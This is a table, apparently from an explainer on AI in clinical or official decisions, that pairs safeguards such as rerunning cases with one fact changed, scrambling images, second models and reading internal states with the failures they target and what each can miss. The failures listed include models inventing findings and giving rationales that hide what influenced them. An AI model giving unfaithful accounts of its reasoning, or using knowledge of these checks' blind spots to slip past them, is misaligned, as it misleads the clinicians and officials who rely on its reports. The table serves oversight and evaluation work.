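| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning cases with one fact changed | The answer depends on something the rationale omits, such as a clinic's name | Factors that nobody thinks to change |
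| Blocking requests without an image | The model describes a scan it never received | A model that receives the scan and ignores it |
| Swapping or scrambling images | The model ignores the image | Shortcuts within the image, such as drains |
| Comparing hospitals and patient groups | The system fails at some hospitals or for some patients | Shortcuts that work equally well in every group compared |
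| Simple, readable models | The stated rule is not the actual rule | Spurious correlations that readers don't notice, and biased inputs |
| Rationales linked to the record | The rationale contains invented findings or cases | Evidence left out, and real evidence the system didn't use |
| Training that penalises ignoring the image | The model answers from the question alone | Unfaithful reasons for a correct answer |
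| A second model that answers independently | The first model's answer is wrong | Mistakes and shortcuts that both models share |
| Deciding before seeing the output | A convincing rationale leads a person to a wrong answer | Errors the person makes alone |
| Disclosure and full logs | Nobody knows that AI was involved, or nobody can rerun the case | Decisions that nobody challenges or reviews |
| Reasons written by the person who decided | An official signs reasons that no person weighed | People's own unfaithful reasons |
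| Reading internal states | The model doesn't write down what influenced it | Whether the model used a fact that it represented |
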